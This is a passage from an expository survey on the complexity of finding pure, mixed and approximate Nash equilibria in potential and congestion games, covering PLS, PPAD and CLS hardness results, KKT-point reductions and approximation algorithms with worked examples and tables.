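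The long improvement paths described earlier show that particular rules can be slow, but this result covers every uncoupled rule, even when players have unlimited computing power and want to cooperate. For every such rule, there is some potential game in which reaching a pure equilibrium takes exponentially long, though that game may be unusual. Babichenko and Rubinstein's theorem extends this to mixed equilibria, with a smaller exponent. Conversely, players can encode messages in their moves, so, as Conitzer and Sandholm observed, the communication needed to reach equilibrium matches the time the best uncoupled rule takes, up to a logarithmic factor.

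The size of the payoff tables does not by itself explain why learning is slow. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an action profile at random and privately tells each player their part, and nobody gains by disobeying. For the two drivers on the narrow lane, one such equilibrium is a signal that tells both to keep left or both to keep right, with equal probability. Hart and Mansour showed that players with private payoffs can find a correlated equilibrium of any game by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in the number of players and the number of digits in the payoffs, even though the tables are exponentially large.

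### Concise games

Despite these bounds, players of a concise game need little communication to find an equilibrium. If everyone knows the game's description, each player can compute the same equilibrium without communicating, using a method agreed on in advance. If each player knows only part of the description, they can announce their parts. For the congestion game with 1,500 delay values, this takes 90,000 bits if each delay has sixty binary digits. The games in the lower bounds are also congestion games, since every exact potential game is one, but those with many players have no short description.

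Few payoff queries are also enough for a concise game if computation is unlimited. Babichenko describes a method by Goldberg and Roth for finding an approximate equilibrium when the game is one of $2^k$ known possibilities. The method computes an equilibrium of a kind of median of the games that fit the answers so far, then checks whether that equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the real game. Each failed check rules out a constant fraction of the remaining games, so the number of queries is polynomial in $k$.

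For concise games, the difficulty therefore lies in the computation. The query bounds rule out a fast algorithm that only runs the program computing the payoffs, without examining how it works, but an algorithm that reads the game's description might still be fast. The evidence against such an algorithm is that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete and, as Anagnostides and colleagues note, finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is complete for the smaller class CLS.

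## Are mixed equilibria easier to compute?

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so an algorithm that may return either kind has more acceptable answers. Sometimes the extra answers make the problem trivial. In the congestion game made from clauses, each clause has a "true" copy and a "false" copy with the same delays. Suppose that every player chooses between the two strategies by tossing a fair coin. In the example with four variables, player 1's expected delay is then $(5+4)/4 = 2.25$ with either strategy, because the other two players in a clause both choose player 1's copy with probability 1/4. Every other player's two strategies also have equal expected delays, so the coin tosses are a mixed equilibrium. This equilibrium can be written down without any computation, but finding a pure equilibrium of such games is PLS-complete.

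The proofs that pure equilibria are hard to find therefore don't show that mixed ones are. Babichenko and Rubinstein point out that earlier proofs of hardness for mixed equilibria in general games don't cover potential games either, because none of the hard games in those proofs has a potential. They call mixed equilibria "arguably the last remaining hope" for computing equilibria of potential games efficiently.

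### Two reasons why a mixed equilibrium exists

Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium without the potential argument. It relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a cube to itself maps some point to itself. One can prove Brouwer's theorem by cutting the cube into small cells and following a path from cell to cell until it ends near such a point.

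The class PPAD captures this kind of argument. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, concerns a directed graph in which every vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines, loops and isolated vertices. Suppose there are eight vertices, with lines $1 \to 4 \to 2 \to 6$ and $7 \to 3$. We know that vertex 1 is the start of a line, and we must find any other end of a line, which here means 6, 7 or 3. Another end must exist because each line has two, so the total number of ends is even. In general, the graph has $2^n$ vertices, and the input contains only two circuits, which compute the next and the previous vertex. Following the line from vertex 1 always finds another end but can take exponentially many steps.

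Finding a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game without a potential is PPAD-complete. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is in PPAD by Nash's argument and in PLS by the potential argument. Most researchers believe that neither class contains the other, in which case a problem in both cannot be complete for either. This gave some reason to hope for a fast algorithm.

### Mixed equilibria as stationary points

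Suppose that each player has two strategies, 0 and 1, and that player $i$ plays strategy 1 with probability $x_i$. Let $P(x)$ be the expected value of the exact potential. While the other players' probabilities stay fixed, $P$ changes along a straight line as $x_i$ changes, and the slope of that line is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = P(1, x_{-i}) - P(0, x_{-i}) = u_i(1, x_{-i}) - u_i(0, x_{-i}).$$

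The slope is what player $i$ gains by playing 1 instead of 0. At a mixed equilibrium it must therefore be zero if $x_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, at least zero if $x_i = 1$, and at most zero if $x_i = 0$. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising $P$ with every $x_i$ between 0 and 1, so the mixed equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy them, called the KKT points of the expected potential. With more strategies per player, the conditions require every strategy a player uses to have the highest slope among that player's strategies.

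The stag hunt has the potential 1 at "both stag", 3 at "both hare" and 0 elsewhere. If the hunters go for the stag with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected potential is

$$P(p, q) = pq + 3(1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{3}{4} + 4\left(p - \tfrac{3}{4}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{3}{4}\right).$$

The slope in $p$ is $4q - 3$ and the slope in $q$ is $4p - 3$. At $(1,1)$ both slopes are 1 and at $(0,0)$ both are −3, so the two pure equilibria meet the KKT conditions. The only other KKT point is $(3/4, 3/4)$, where both slopes are zero. At that point, each hunter's expected payoff from hunting the stag is 3, the same as the certain payoff from hunting a hare.

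This mixed equilibrium is a saddle point. If only one hunter changes their probability, the potential $P$ stays at 0.75. If both raise their probabilities by 0.1, $P$ rises to 0.79, and if one raises theirs by 0.1 while the other lowers theirs by 0.1, $P$ falls to 0.71. The point counts as a solution because neither hunter gains by moving alone, even though it isn't a local maximum.

### Continuous local search

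In 2011, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *Continuous Local Search*, defined the class CLS for problems of this kind. Its defining problem has two continuous functions on the unit cube. The function $g$ moves each point to another point, and $p$ gives each point a value between 0 and 1. The task is to find a point $x$ at which $g$ makes no real progress in lowering the value:

$$p(g(x)) \ge p(x) - \varepsilon.$$

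The input also includes a limit on how fast the two functions can change.

Both existence arguments apply, so the problem is in both PLS and PPAD. Applying $g$ repeatedly must reach a solution within about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, by the same argument as for moves that each gain more than $\varepsilon$, and this puts the problem in PLS. It is also in PPAD because $g$ is continuous and so has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Near that point $g$ barely moves $x$, so $p$ barely changes and $x$ is a solution.

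For a congestion game, $g$ can be a small step in which every player shifts some probability towards strategies with higher payoffs, and $p$ is the expected potential with its sign reversed and its range rescaled. In the stag hunt, repeating such steps leads from $(0.8, 0.8)$ to "both stag" and from $(0.7, 0.7)$ to "both hare", while at $(0.75, 0.75)$ the probabilities don't change. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is in CLS, including when players choose routes through a network. They conjectured that CLS is strictly smaller than the intersection of PPAD and PLS.

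Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, refuted the conjecture by proving that CLS equals that intersection. Until then, the only known complete problems for the intersection were artificial. In one of them, the input is an End-of-Line graph and an unrelated local search problem, and the task is to solve either one. We can translate any problem in both classes into this one by translating it into each half separately, since a solution to either half gives a solution of the original.

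The proof reduces this artificial problem to finding an approximate KKT point of a smooth function on a square. It draws the End-of-Line graph as paths across the square. The function falls along a path to a higher-numbered vertex and rises along a path to a lower-numbered one. On the line $1 \to 4 \to 2 \to 6$, it falls from 1 to 4, rises from 4 to 2 and falls again to 6. The end of the line is a KKT point, as intended, but so are 4 and 2, where the direction changes. At each of these unwanted points, the proof inserts a "labyrinth" that encodes the local search problem and has KKT points only at solutions to that problem. Any KKT point therefore solves either the End-of-Line problem or the local search problem.

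Relaxing the goal from a local minimum to a KKT point matters because, as Fearnley and colleagues note, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimum of a continuous function in general unless P equals NP. A KKT point, by contrast, always exists on a bounded region and is easy to check. The hardness of finding a KKT point also depends on requiring exponential precision. If $\varepsilon$ is not too small, a solution can be found quickly by the potential argument.

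### Congestion games

The theorem about smooth functions left the question open for games, whose potentials have a much simpler form. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. They build an identical-interest game from a function on the square, and the game's equilibria give KKT points of that function.

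As in their work on communication, the players choose points, and a penalty for distance keeps mixed strategies from spreading out. Each player must now have a short list of strategies, so a team of players sets the binary digits of each coordinate. But moving from 0111 to 1000 is a tiny step that changes four digits, so a player who changes only one digit may make things worse. The construction therefore includes a player who can make the step alone by overriding the last digits of a number. This player also gains by overriding teammates who randomise.

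Additional players compute the function, one for each gate of its circuit. Because all players share the same interests, a player might report a wrong value to raise the payoff at the next gate. To prevent this, the payoffs shrink from each gate to the next, so those at the end of a long circuit are exponentially small.

Each payoff in the finished game is a sum of terms that each depend on the strategies of only five players. The equivalent congestion game is therefore short, because the construction that needed one resource for every profile can be applied to each group of five separately, and a group with two strategies per player has only 32 profiles. The result also implies that finding a KKT point is CLS-complete for polynomials of degree five.

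The theorem left two natural kinds of game open. It did not cover games of choosing routes, because the resources in this construction are not roads. It also did not cover coordination games on graphs, in which each player chooses one strategy to use against every neighbour, and each pair of neighbours receives a common payoff. Weighted Max-Cut is a game of this type.

### Squares without squares

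Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (September 2026) settled both cases in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*. They proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete for coordination games on graphs, even with two strategies per player, and for network congestion games, even when every road's delay is proportional to its number of users.

They started from a recent theorem by Fearnley and three co-authors that finding a KKT point of a quadratic polynomial on a cube is CLS-complete. Such polynomials may contain squares such as $z^2$, but the expected potential of a coordination game on a graph is bilinear, meaning quadratic without squares, because each of its terms multiplies the probabilities of two different players.

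Replacing $z$ by two copies, $x$ and $y$, and writing $xy$ for $z^2$ can create KKT points that do not give solutions of the original problem. For example, the only KKT point when minimising $z^2 - z/2$ for $z$ between 0 and 1 is $z = 1/4$. The version with copies is $xy - (x+y)/4$, which has a KKT point at $x = y = 1/4$ but also at $x = 0, y = 1$ and at $x = 1, y = 0$. At these extra points $x$ and $y$ differ, and their average, 1/2, is not a KKT point of the original problem.

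Adding terms that force the copies to agree everywhere cannot work, because a bilinear polynomial always has a minimum at which every variable is 0 or 1, and in the example no such point gives $z = 1/4$. The construction therefore needs another way to extract a solution from such points, and Anagnostides and colleagues give one.

A grid search can find a KKT point of the quadratic polynomial $p$. It divides the range of each variable into a fine grid and looks for a grid point where moving any single variable to an adjacent value does not lower $p$. For example, with eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, the search for the minimum of $z^2 - z/2$ stops at $2/7$, close to the true minimizer $1/4$. If the grid is fine enough, a known rounding method turns the grid point into an exact KKT point. This search problem is in PLS, so it reduces to local Max-Cut. The reduction produces a bilinear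 function $h$ of bits with integer coefficients, and any local minimum of $h$ leads to a KKT point of $p$.

The full construction combines $h$ with the copies in one bilinear polynomial $\Phi$, which we want to minimise. For every bit of $h$ it has two "control" variables, $s$ and $s'$, and a complete pair of copies, $x$ and $y$, of the variables of $p$. For each bit, the slopes of $\Phi$ are

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial s} = \frac{R}{2} + \frac{s - s'}{16}, \qquad \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial s'} = \frac{R}{2} - \frac{s - s'}{16},$$

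$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\tau^2}{4}\big(F_i + \kappa_i (x_i - y_i)\big) - \tau R, \qquad \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y_i} = \frac{\tau^2}{4}\big(F_i - \kappa_i (x_i - y_i)\big) + \tau R.$$

Here $F_i$ is the slope of $p$ at the midpoint of the two copies, and $\tau$ and $\kappa_i$ are positive constants. The quantity $R$ is close to the change in $h$ when the bit switches from 0 to 1.

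At a KKT point the two controls are equal. Suppose $s > s'$. Then $s > 0$ and $s' < 1$, so the KKT conditions for a minimum require the slope in $s$ to be at most zero and the slope in $s'$ to be at least zero. But the slope in $s$ exceeds the slope in $s'$ by $(s - s')/8 > 0$, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes $s < s'$.

Suppose the controls for some bit lie strictly between 0 and 1. Their slopes must be zero, so $R = 0$, and the last terms in the slopes for $x_i$ and $y_i$ vanish. The copies must then agree, by the argument we used to show that the controls are equal. Both slopes are then a positive multiple of $F_i$, so the common value of the copies is a KKT point of $p$.

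If instead every control is 0 or 1, we use the controls as the input bits of $h$. $R$ is within 9/16 of the change in $h$ from switching a bit on. If the control is 0, the KKT conditions give $R \ge 0$, so the change in $h$ is at least −9/16. This change is a whole number, so it is at least 0, and switching the bit on does not lower $h$. Likewise, if the control is 1, switching the bit off does not lower $h$. The bits are therefore a local minimum of $h$, which leads to a KKT point of $p$ through the grid.

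This rules out the shortcut from the Max-Cut game, where having every player flip a fair coin gave a mixed equilibrium without any search. Here an equilibrium yields a solution of the original problem whether a player's control is truly mixed or the players settle on pure strategies.

### From polynomials to roads

Turning the polynomial into a coordination game is simple. Each variable becomes a player, and a term $w x_i x_j$ becomes a payoff of $-w$ to both players $i$ and $j$ if both choose strategy 1. The single-variable terms become payoffs from games with one extra player, whose own choice has no effect.

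The step to road networks adapts the grid that Ackermann and colleagues used for pure equilibria. Each player now has a row and a matching column for each of their two strategies. Two routes of different players share one short road, whose delay depends on the coordination game's payoff for that pair of strategies. Where a player's own two routes would cross, a bridge prevents turning from one into the other. Every other route takes longer whatever the other players do, so no player uses it, even with a small probability.

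The grid needs roads with fixed delays, but every delay in the theorem must be proportional to the number of users. For a game with $N$ players, the proof puts $16N^3$ extra travellers on each such road, and these travellers have no other route. With ten players, that is 16,000 extra travellers per road. To give a road a delay of $z$, each user contributes $z/16{,}001$, so a single player who joins the extra travellers faces a delay of exactly $z$.

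### When the numbers are small

The hardness of finding a KKT point of a bilinear polynomial depends on coefficients with many digits. If the coefficients are small whole numbers, the potential has a small range, so improving play in the corresponding coordination game soon stops at a pure equilibrium, which is also a KKT point.

In November 2026, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis proved in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* that squared terms change this.

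| Polynomial | Coefficients with many digits | Small whole-number coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, with squares | CLS-complete | CLS-complete |
| Bilinear, without squares | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

Their proof replaces each tiny coefficient with a chain of extra variables. In a simplified version where the signal $x$ enters from only one end, the variables in the chain equal $x/3, x/6, x/12$ and so on at any KKT point. After $k$ halvings, the chain reproduces the effect of a coefficient of $2^{-k}$, although every number in the polynomial has few digits.

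### What the evidence is worth

CLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PLS-completeness. A fast algorithm for every problem in PLS, or for every problem in PPAD, would solve every problem in CLS, but nobody knows how to use fast algorithms for CLS to solve all of PLS or all of PPAD. If someone found a fast algorithm for mixed equilibria of coordination games on graphs, then given any two-player game and any congestion game, we could quickly find either a mixed equilibrium of the two-player game or a pure equilibrium of the congestion game, but we could not choose which.

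Further evidence comes from *Hardness of Continuous Local Search*, in which Hubáček and Yogev gave the first hardness results for CLS. They add a meter to End-of-Line that gives each vertex's distance from the start. The meter acts as a potential, which helps to place the problem in CLS. Even a randomized algorithm that can only query the graph's successor, predecessor and meter needs at least on the order of $2^{n/2}/\sqrt{n}$ queries for a graph with $2^n$ vertices.

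Hubáček and Yogev also proved that examining the circuits themselves does not make the problem easy if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some rearrangements of strings are easy to compute but hard to undo. The second, which is much stronger, is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, meaning we can scramble programs so well that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original.

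Later work replaced obfuscation with more standard assumptions. Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the Decisional Diffie-Hellman Assumption*, assume that a problem about powers in certain groups is hard. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, assume that linear equations with small errors are hard to solve, together with a widely believed complexity assumption. SNARGs are short proofs that a computation is correct. They can be used to turn a long computation into a line whose vertices are its successive stages, each with a proof attached. Finding the end of the line then means finding the result of the computation.

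Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026), in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, observe that cryptographic results of this type apply to a small subclass of CLS, and hence to CLS itself. Their own theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it concerns a setting where everyone can look up values of a completely random function. In that setting, one can quickly generate problems in the intersection of PPAD and PLS that an algorithm making polynomially many look-ups almost never solves. Real programs contain no such function, and Fleming and colleagues note that this kind of hardness does not carry over to explicit circuits in general.

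Like the PLS-completeness results, these do not show that typical road networks are difficult.

### Pure and mixed equilibria compared

| | Pure equilibrium, potential game | Mixed equilibrium, potential game | Mixed equilibrium, general game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why one exists | the potential has a maximum | either argument | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem |
| Condition for a solution | local maximum of the potential | KKT point of the expected potential | fixed point of a continuous map |
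| Concise games | PLS-complete | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Two players, full payoff tables | easy | easy | PPAD-complete |

In the first two columns, the entries for concise games refer to congestion games. With three or more players, the PPAD result is for approximate equilibria, because in some general games every equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

The last row shows the largest practical difference a potential makes. Finding an equilibrium is hard even for two players whose payoffs are written out in full, unless the game has a potential, in which case scanning the payoff table for a pure equilibrium is enough.

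The scan no longer helps if both players must use the same strategy. The expected potential then contains squares of the probabilities again. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose different sides and 0 if they choose the same side. In both pure equilibria the players choose different sides, and the only symmetric equilibrium has both tossing a fair coin. Anagnostides and colleagues credit Ghosh and Hollender with proving that finding a symmetric equilibrium is CLS-complete, even in two-player games where the players' roles are interchangeable and their payoffs are identical.

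## Are approximate equilibria easier to reach?

Letting players randomise does not make equilibria of potential games easy to compute. Another way to weaken the goal is to let players ignore small gains. How much this helps depends on what counts as small, and researchers use three different tests:

- In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ by switching alone.
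- In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can divide their cost by more than $\alpha$ by switching alone, so $c_i(s) \le \alpha \, c_i(s_i', s_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$.
- In an ε-local optimum of the potential, no player's switch improves the potential by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its value.

Cutting a 60-minute trip to 50 minutes saves a driver 10 minutes, and so does cutting an 11-minute trip to 1 minute. But the first change divides the travel time by only 1.2, while the second divides it by 11.

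*Approximate local search in combinatorial optimization* (2004) gives an algorithm that finds an ε-local optimum in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\varepsilon$, as long as it can search a solution's neighbours quickly. But in a congestion game, an ε-local optimum can be far from an equilibrium by either of the other tests. Suppose driver 1 has only one route, which takes 1,000 minutes, and driver 2 is on a 10-minute route but could take an empty 1-minute one. If driver 2 switches, the potential falls from 1,010 to 1,001, which is less than 1%. The profile is therefore a 1%-local optimum, even though driver 2 could cut their time to a tenth. If all the delays were a thousand times longer, driver 2 could save 9,000 minutes and the profile would still be a 1%-local optimum.

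The potential adds up delays across the whole game, so one player's cost may be a tiny part of it. Chien and Sinclair add in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* that selfish players could not easily follow the 2004 algorithm, because they would have to know the potential and limit their moves accordingly.

### Ignoring gains of at most ε

As in games with infinite strategy sets, if the players of an exact potential game move only when they gain more than $\varepsilon$, play stops at an ε-equilibrium after fewer than $R/\varepsilon$ moves, where $R$ is the range of the potential. When every payoff is between 0 and 1, $R$ is at most the number of players $n$, so play stops after fewer than $n/\varepsilon$ moves, in any order. With thirty players and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is fewer than 3,000 moves, even if the game has a billion profiles.

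This bound also limits how strong a hardness result can be. Babichenko and Rubinstein extend their communication lower bound for games with many players to $\varepsilon$-equilibria, but only for exponentially small $\varepsilon$. They note that this is roughly the strongest result possible, because best-response play reaches an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium quickly when $\varepsilon$ is larger.

Making $\varepsilon$ small enough to guarantee an exact equilibrium does not give a fast algorithm. If every payoff has $b$ binary digits after the point, two different payoffs differ by at least $2^{-b}$, so an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is certain to be exact only if $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-b}$. The bound then grows to about $n \cdot 2^b$ moves, which is about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ for thirty players and sixty digits.

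If every payoff is 0 or 1, each improving move gains 1, so play in a game with an exact potential stops at an exact equilibrium within $n$ moves. This argument fails when the potential is only ordinal. In the party affiliation game, every improving move raises the mover's payoff from −1 to 1, but it may raise the ordinal potential, a sum of weights, by only a tiny part of its range. Because every improving move gains 2, any ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ below 2 is exact. Finding one is PLS-complete, because finding a local optimum of weighted Max-Cut is a special case.

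Requiring payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 also affects what $\varepsilon$ means. To meet this requirement in a congestion game, we divide all costs by the largest possible one. If a trip could take up to 1,000 minutes in the worst traffic, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ stands for 10 minutes. A driver on a three-hour trip may not care about saving 10 minutes, but a driver on an 11-minute trip probably would. The α-approximate equilibrium avoids this problem by comparing each player's possible saving with that player's own cost.

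### Hardness for every factor

Skopalik and Vöcking (2007), in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, proved that finding an α-approximate equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-hard for every polynomial-time computable $\alpha > 1$, even if α grows with the size of the game. The problem is also in PLS, so it is PLS-complete.

Skopalik and Vöcking's proof turns the circuit from a FLIP problem into a game with one player for each gate. The delays of a gate player's two strategies always differ by a factor of more than $\alpha$, so any gate player who can improve can do so by more than that factor. Feeding the circuit's output back into its input is difficult because the output players have much smaller delays at stake than the input players and cannot make them move. The proof therefore adds "clock" players with large delays at stake, who count downwards and trigger changes to the input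 as they go.

Scheder and Tantow (2025) give a much shorter proof in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, starting from the PLS-complete problem with ranked clauses of four variables.

As in Fabrikant and colleagues' clause game, each variable is a player who chooses "true" or "false", but each clause is now a single resource. A player uses each clause that contains their variable but is not satisfied by their chosen value. If all the players whose variables are in a clause use it, the clause is violated and each of them incurs a cost equal to its weight. Otherwise, the clause costs its users nothing.

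With ordinary weights, an improving move in such a game may reduce the mover's cost by only a small fraction. Suppose the clauses are "not $y$" with weight 8, "$x$" with weight 2, "not $x$" with weight 2, and "$x$ or $y$" with weight 1. If both variables are false, player $x$ has cost $2 + 1 = 3$. Switching to true would reduce this to 2, so the profile is not a local optimum. But the switch divides the cost by only 1.5, and player $y$ has no improving move, so the profile is a 2-approximate equilibrium.

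Ranked weights remove this problem. The highest-ranked clause whose status changes decides whether a move is improving, so we can replace the weights $1, 2, 4, \dots$ by $1, 1+\alpha, (1+\alpha)^2, \dots$ without changing which moves improve the assignment. Suppose a player's switch improves the assignment, and clause $j$ is the highest-ranked clause that changes. The player pays at least $(1+\alpha)^j$ before the switch. Afterwards, the player can pay only for lower-ranked clauses, which together cost at most

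$$1 + (1+\alpha) + \dots + (1+\alpha)^{j-1} = \frac{(1+\alpha)^j - 1}{\alpha}.$$

The switch therefore divides the player's cost by more than $\alpha$. If no player can do that, the assignment is a local optimum.

For $\alpha = 2$, the weights are $1, 3, 9, 27, \ldots$ A player who escapes a violated clause of weight 27 then has cost at most $1 + 3 + 9 = 13$, less than half of 27. With the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8, the cost might fall only from 8 to 7. For $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and 100 clauses, the largest weight has about 300 digits, so the game's description is still short. Each player has only two strategies, and at most four players can use each resource.

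### Symmetric games with bounded jumps

The first fast convergence result for α-approximate equilibria requires two conditions. Chien and Sinclair assume that the game is symmetric, meaning that all players have the same strategies, and that one more user multiplies a resource's delay by at most a factor $\beta$:

$$d_r(k+1) \le \beta \, d_r(k).$$

They call this a bounded jump. Players move only if they can save more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their current cost, as if switching carried a fee proportional to that cost. Whoever can save the largest fraction moves next. If no player's cost ever exceeds $C$, play stops after at most about

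$$\frac{\beta n}{\varepsilon} \ln(nC)$$

moves. With thirty players, $\beta = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and costs of up to 1,000, this is about 6,200 moves. If costs can reach a billion billion, it is still only about 27,000, because the bound depends on the number of digits in $C$ rather than on $C$ itself.

The proof shows that every move lowers Rosenthal's potential $\Phi$ by more than a fraction $\varepsilon/(\beta n)$. Since $\Phi$ is at most the sum of the players' costs, the player with the highest cost, $h$, pays at least $\Phi/n$. Suppose player $i$ moves next and pays $x$ afterwards. Since the game is symmetric, $h$ could have switched to the same strategy instead. Each resource in it would have had at most one more user than after $i$'s move, so $h$ would have paid at most $\beta x$. The player who moves is the one who can save the largest fraction of their cost, so $i$ must have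 been paying at least $1/\beta$ of what $h$ pays, and therefore at least $\Phi/(\beta n)$. The move saved $i$ more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that cost, and $\Phi$ fell by the same amount.

Chien and Sinclair prove a similar bound for any order of moves in which every player regularly gets a chance to move. They also allow a fixed number of resources to have unbounded jumps.

Finding an exact equilibrium remains PLS-complete even for symmetric games with bounded jumps. But the bounded-jump condition does exclude the "tags" that Fabrikant and colleagues used to make any congestion game symmetric, because a tag has zero delay for one user and an enormous delay for two. Without this condition, the theorem would therefore give fast convergence in every congestion game.

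Without symmetry, $h$ may be unable to copy $i$'s strategy. The player who moves may then have a tiny cost, so the move barely changes the potential. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008), Skopalik and Vöcking's full paper, shows that even with bounded jumps, some congestion games have starting profiles from which play takes exponentially long to reach an α-approximate equilibrium, however the moves are chosen, if each move must divide the mover's cost by at least $\alpha$.

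### Low total cost without an equilibrium

Play can reach a low total cost long before it reaches an equilibrium. *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games* (Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues) studies congestion games that have bounded jumps but need not be symmetric. As in Chien and Sinclair's model, players move only if they can save more than a given fraction of their cost, and everyone regularly gets a chance to move. After a polynomial number of moves, the total cost is close to the lowest possible total multiplied by the price of anarchy, which is the worst ratio of an equilibrium's total cost to that lowest total. With linear delays, the price of anarchy is 2.5.

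Let $\Delta$ be the sum of what each player could save by switching alone. For linear delays, Awerbuch and colleagues show that the total cost is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total plus $2\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is small compared with the total cost, the total is at most slightly above 2.5 times the lowest possible. If $\Delta$ is large, one of the $n$ players can save at least $\Delta/n$, and that player's move lowers the potential by a substantial fraction, which can happen only polynomially many times. The total may rise again later, but it exceeds this bound at only polynomially many profiles.

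A player with a very small cost may still be able to save most of it by deviating from such a profile, because the saving adds almost nothing to $\Delta$. The profile therefore need not be an α-approximate equilibrium.

Without the rule that players ignore small savings, the total cost can remain far above its minimum even after exponentially many best responses. Awerbuch and colleagues construct games with linear delays in which it can still exceed the minimum by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ after that many moves.

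### Constant factors for polynomial delays

In asymmetric games, an algorithm can reach an approximate equilibrium quickly by choosing the starting profile and the order of moves. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2011) gives such an algorithm for delays that are polynomials with no negative coefficients. With linear delays, the algorithm finds a $(2+\varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. With polynomials of a fixed degree $d$, the approximation factor is $d^{O(d)}$, which does not depend on the number of players.

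The algorithm first computes the lowest cost each player could have if playing alone, and starts each player on a strategy that achieves it. It then sorts the players into blocks by these costs, highest first, so that costs within a block differ by at most a factor polynomial in $n$. It processes the blocks in order. During a block's turn, its players may move if doing so cuts their cost by a factor of more than $p$, which is slightly above 2. Players in the next block may move if doing so cuts theirs by a factor of more than $q$, which is slightly above 1. When no player in either block can make such a move, the algorithm permanently fixes the current block's strategies and moves on to the next block.

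Each stage is short because the players who move have costs of similar size, so every move lowers the group's potential by a sizeable fraction. It is harder to show that later moves don't disturb the players who have already stopped. The proof uses the fact that, with linear delays, if no player can divide their cost by more than $q$, then the potential is at most $2q/(2-q)$ times its minimum, a factor of about 2 when $q$ is close to 1. By the time a block's players may move only if doing so divides their cost by more than $p$, the block has already reached a state where none of them can divide their cost by more than $q$.

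Suppose these players now move, while everyone else stays put, and their potential falls from $\Phi$ to $\Phi'$. A player who pays $c$ after their last move paid more than $pc$ before it, so that move lowered the potential by more than $(p-1)c$. The final potential $\Phi'$ is at most the sum of these costs $c$, so

$$\Phi - \Phi' > (p-1)\Phi', \quad \text{which gives} \quad \Phi' < \Phi/p.$$

But the block had already settled, so its minimum potential is about $\Phi/2$ or more. Since the algorithm sets $p$ slightly higher than the exact ratio, $\Phi'$ would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

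The full argument must also allow for moves by players in the next block, whose costs are much smaller. These moves can set off further moves in the current block, but only if the potential of all the players who move is small compared with the costs of the blocks that have already stopped. The players in the stopped blocks therefore see little change in their own costs or in the costs of their alternatives. At the end, no player can reduce their cost by a factor much larger than $p$.

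This does not contradict the exponentially long sequences in other games with bounded jumps, because those start from badly chosen profiles.

### The best known factors

*Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, 2020) reduced the factors by letting players respond to modified delays during part of the algorithm. The modified delays lead a block to a profile with a lower potential, so the threshold $p$ can be lower too. The table gives the factor for polynomial delays of each degree, omitting an arbitrarily small additive $\varepsilon$.

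| Degree of the delays | Earlier factor | Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 |

Nobody appears to have improved on these factors as of late 2026. For linear delays, finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete, but the known hardness proofs do not rule out reaching any factor above 1 in polynomial time. Caragiannis and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach $1+\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, and said they believed it could not.

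The same approach works in other games. If players have different weights, linear delays still guarantee a pure equilibrium, and *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate one within a factor of just over $(3+\sqrt{5})/2 \approx 2.62$. With quadratic or steeper delays, a weighted game may have no pure equilibrium, but the same paper proves that a $d!$-approximate one always exists for delays of degree $d$. Its algorithm achieves an approximation factor of $d^{2d+o(d)}$, which *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018) improves to $d^{d+o(d)}$.

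In cut games, which are weighted Max-Cut played for payoffs, the approximation factor limits how much a player can multiply their payoff by switching sides. *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) lowered the best known factor from 3 to 2.7371, using an algorithm that looks for groups of players who can all improve considerably by switching at the same time.

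### Why steep delays matter

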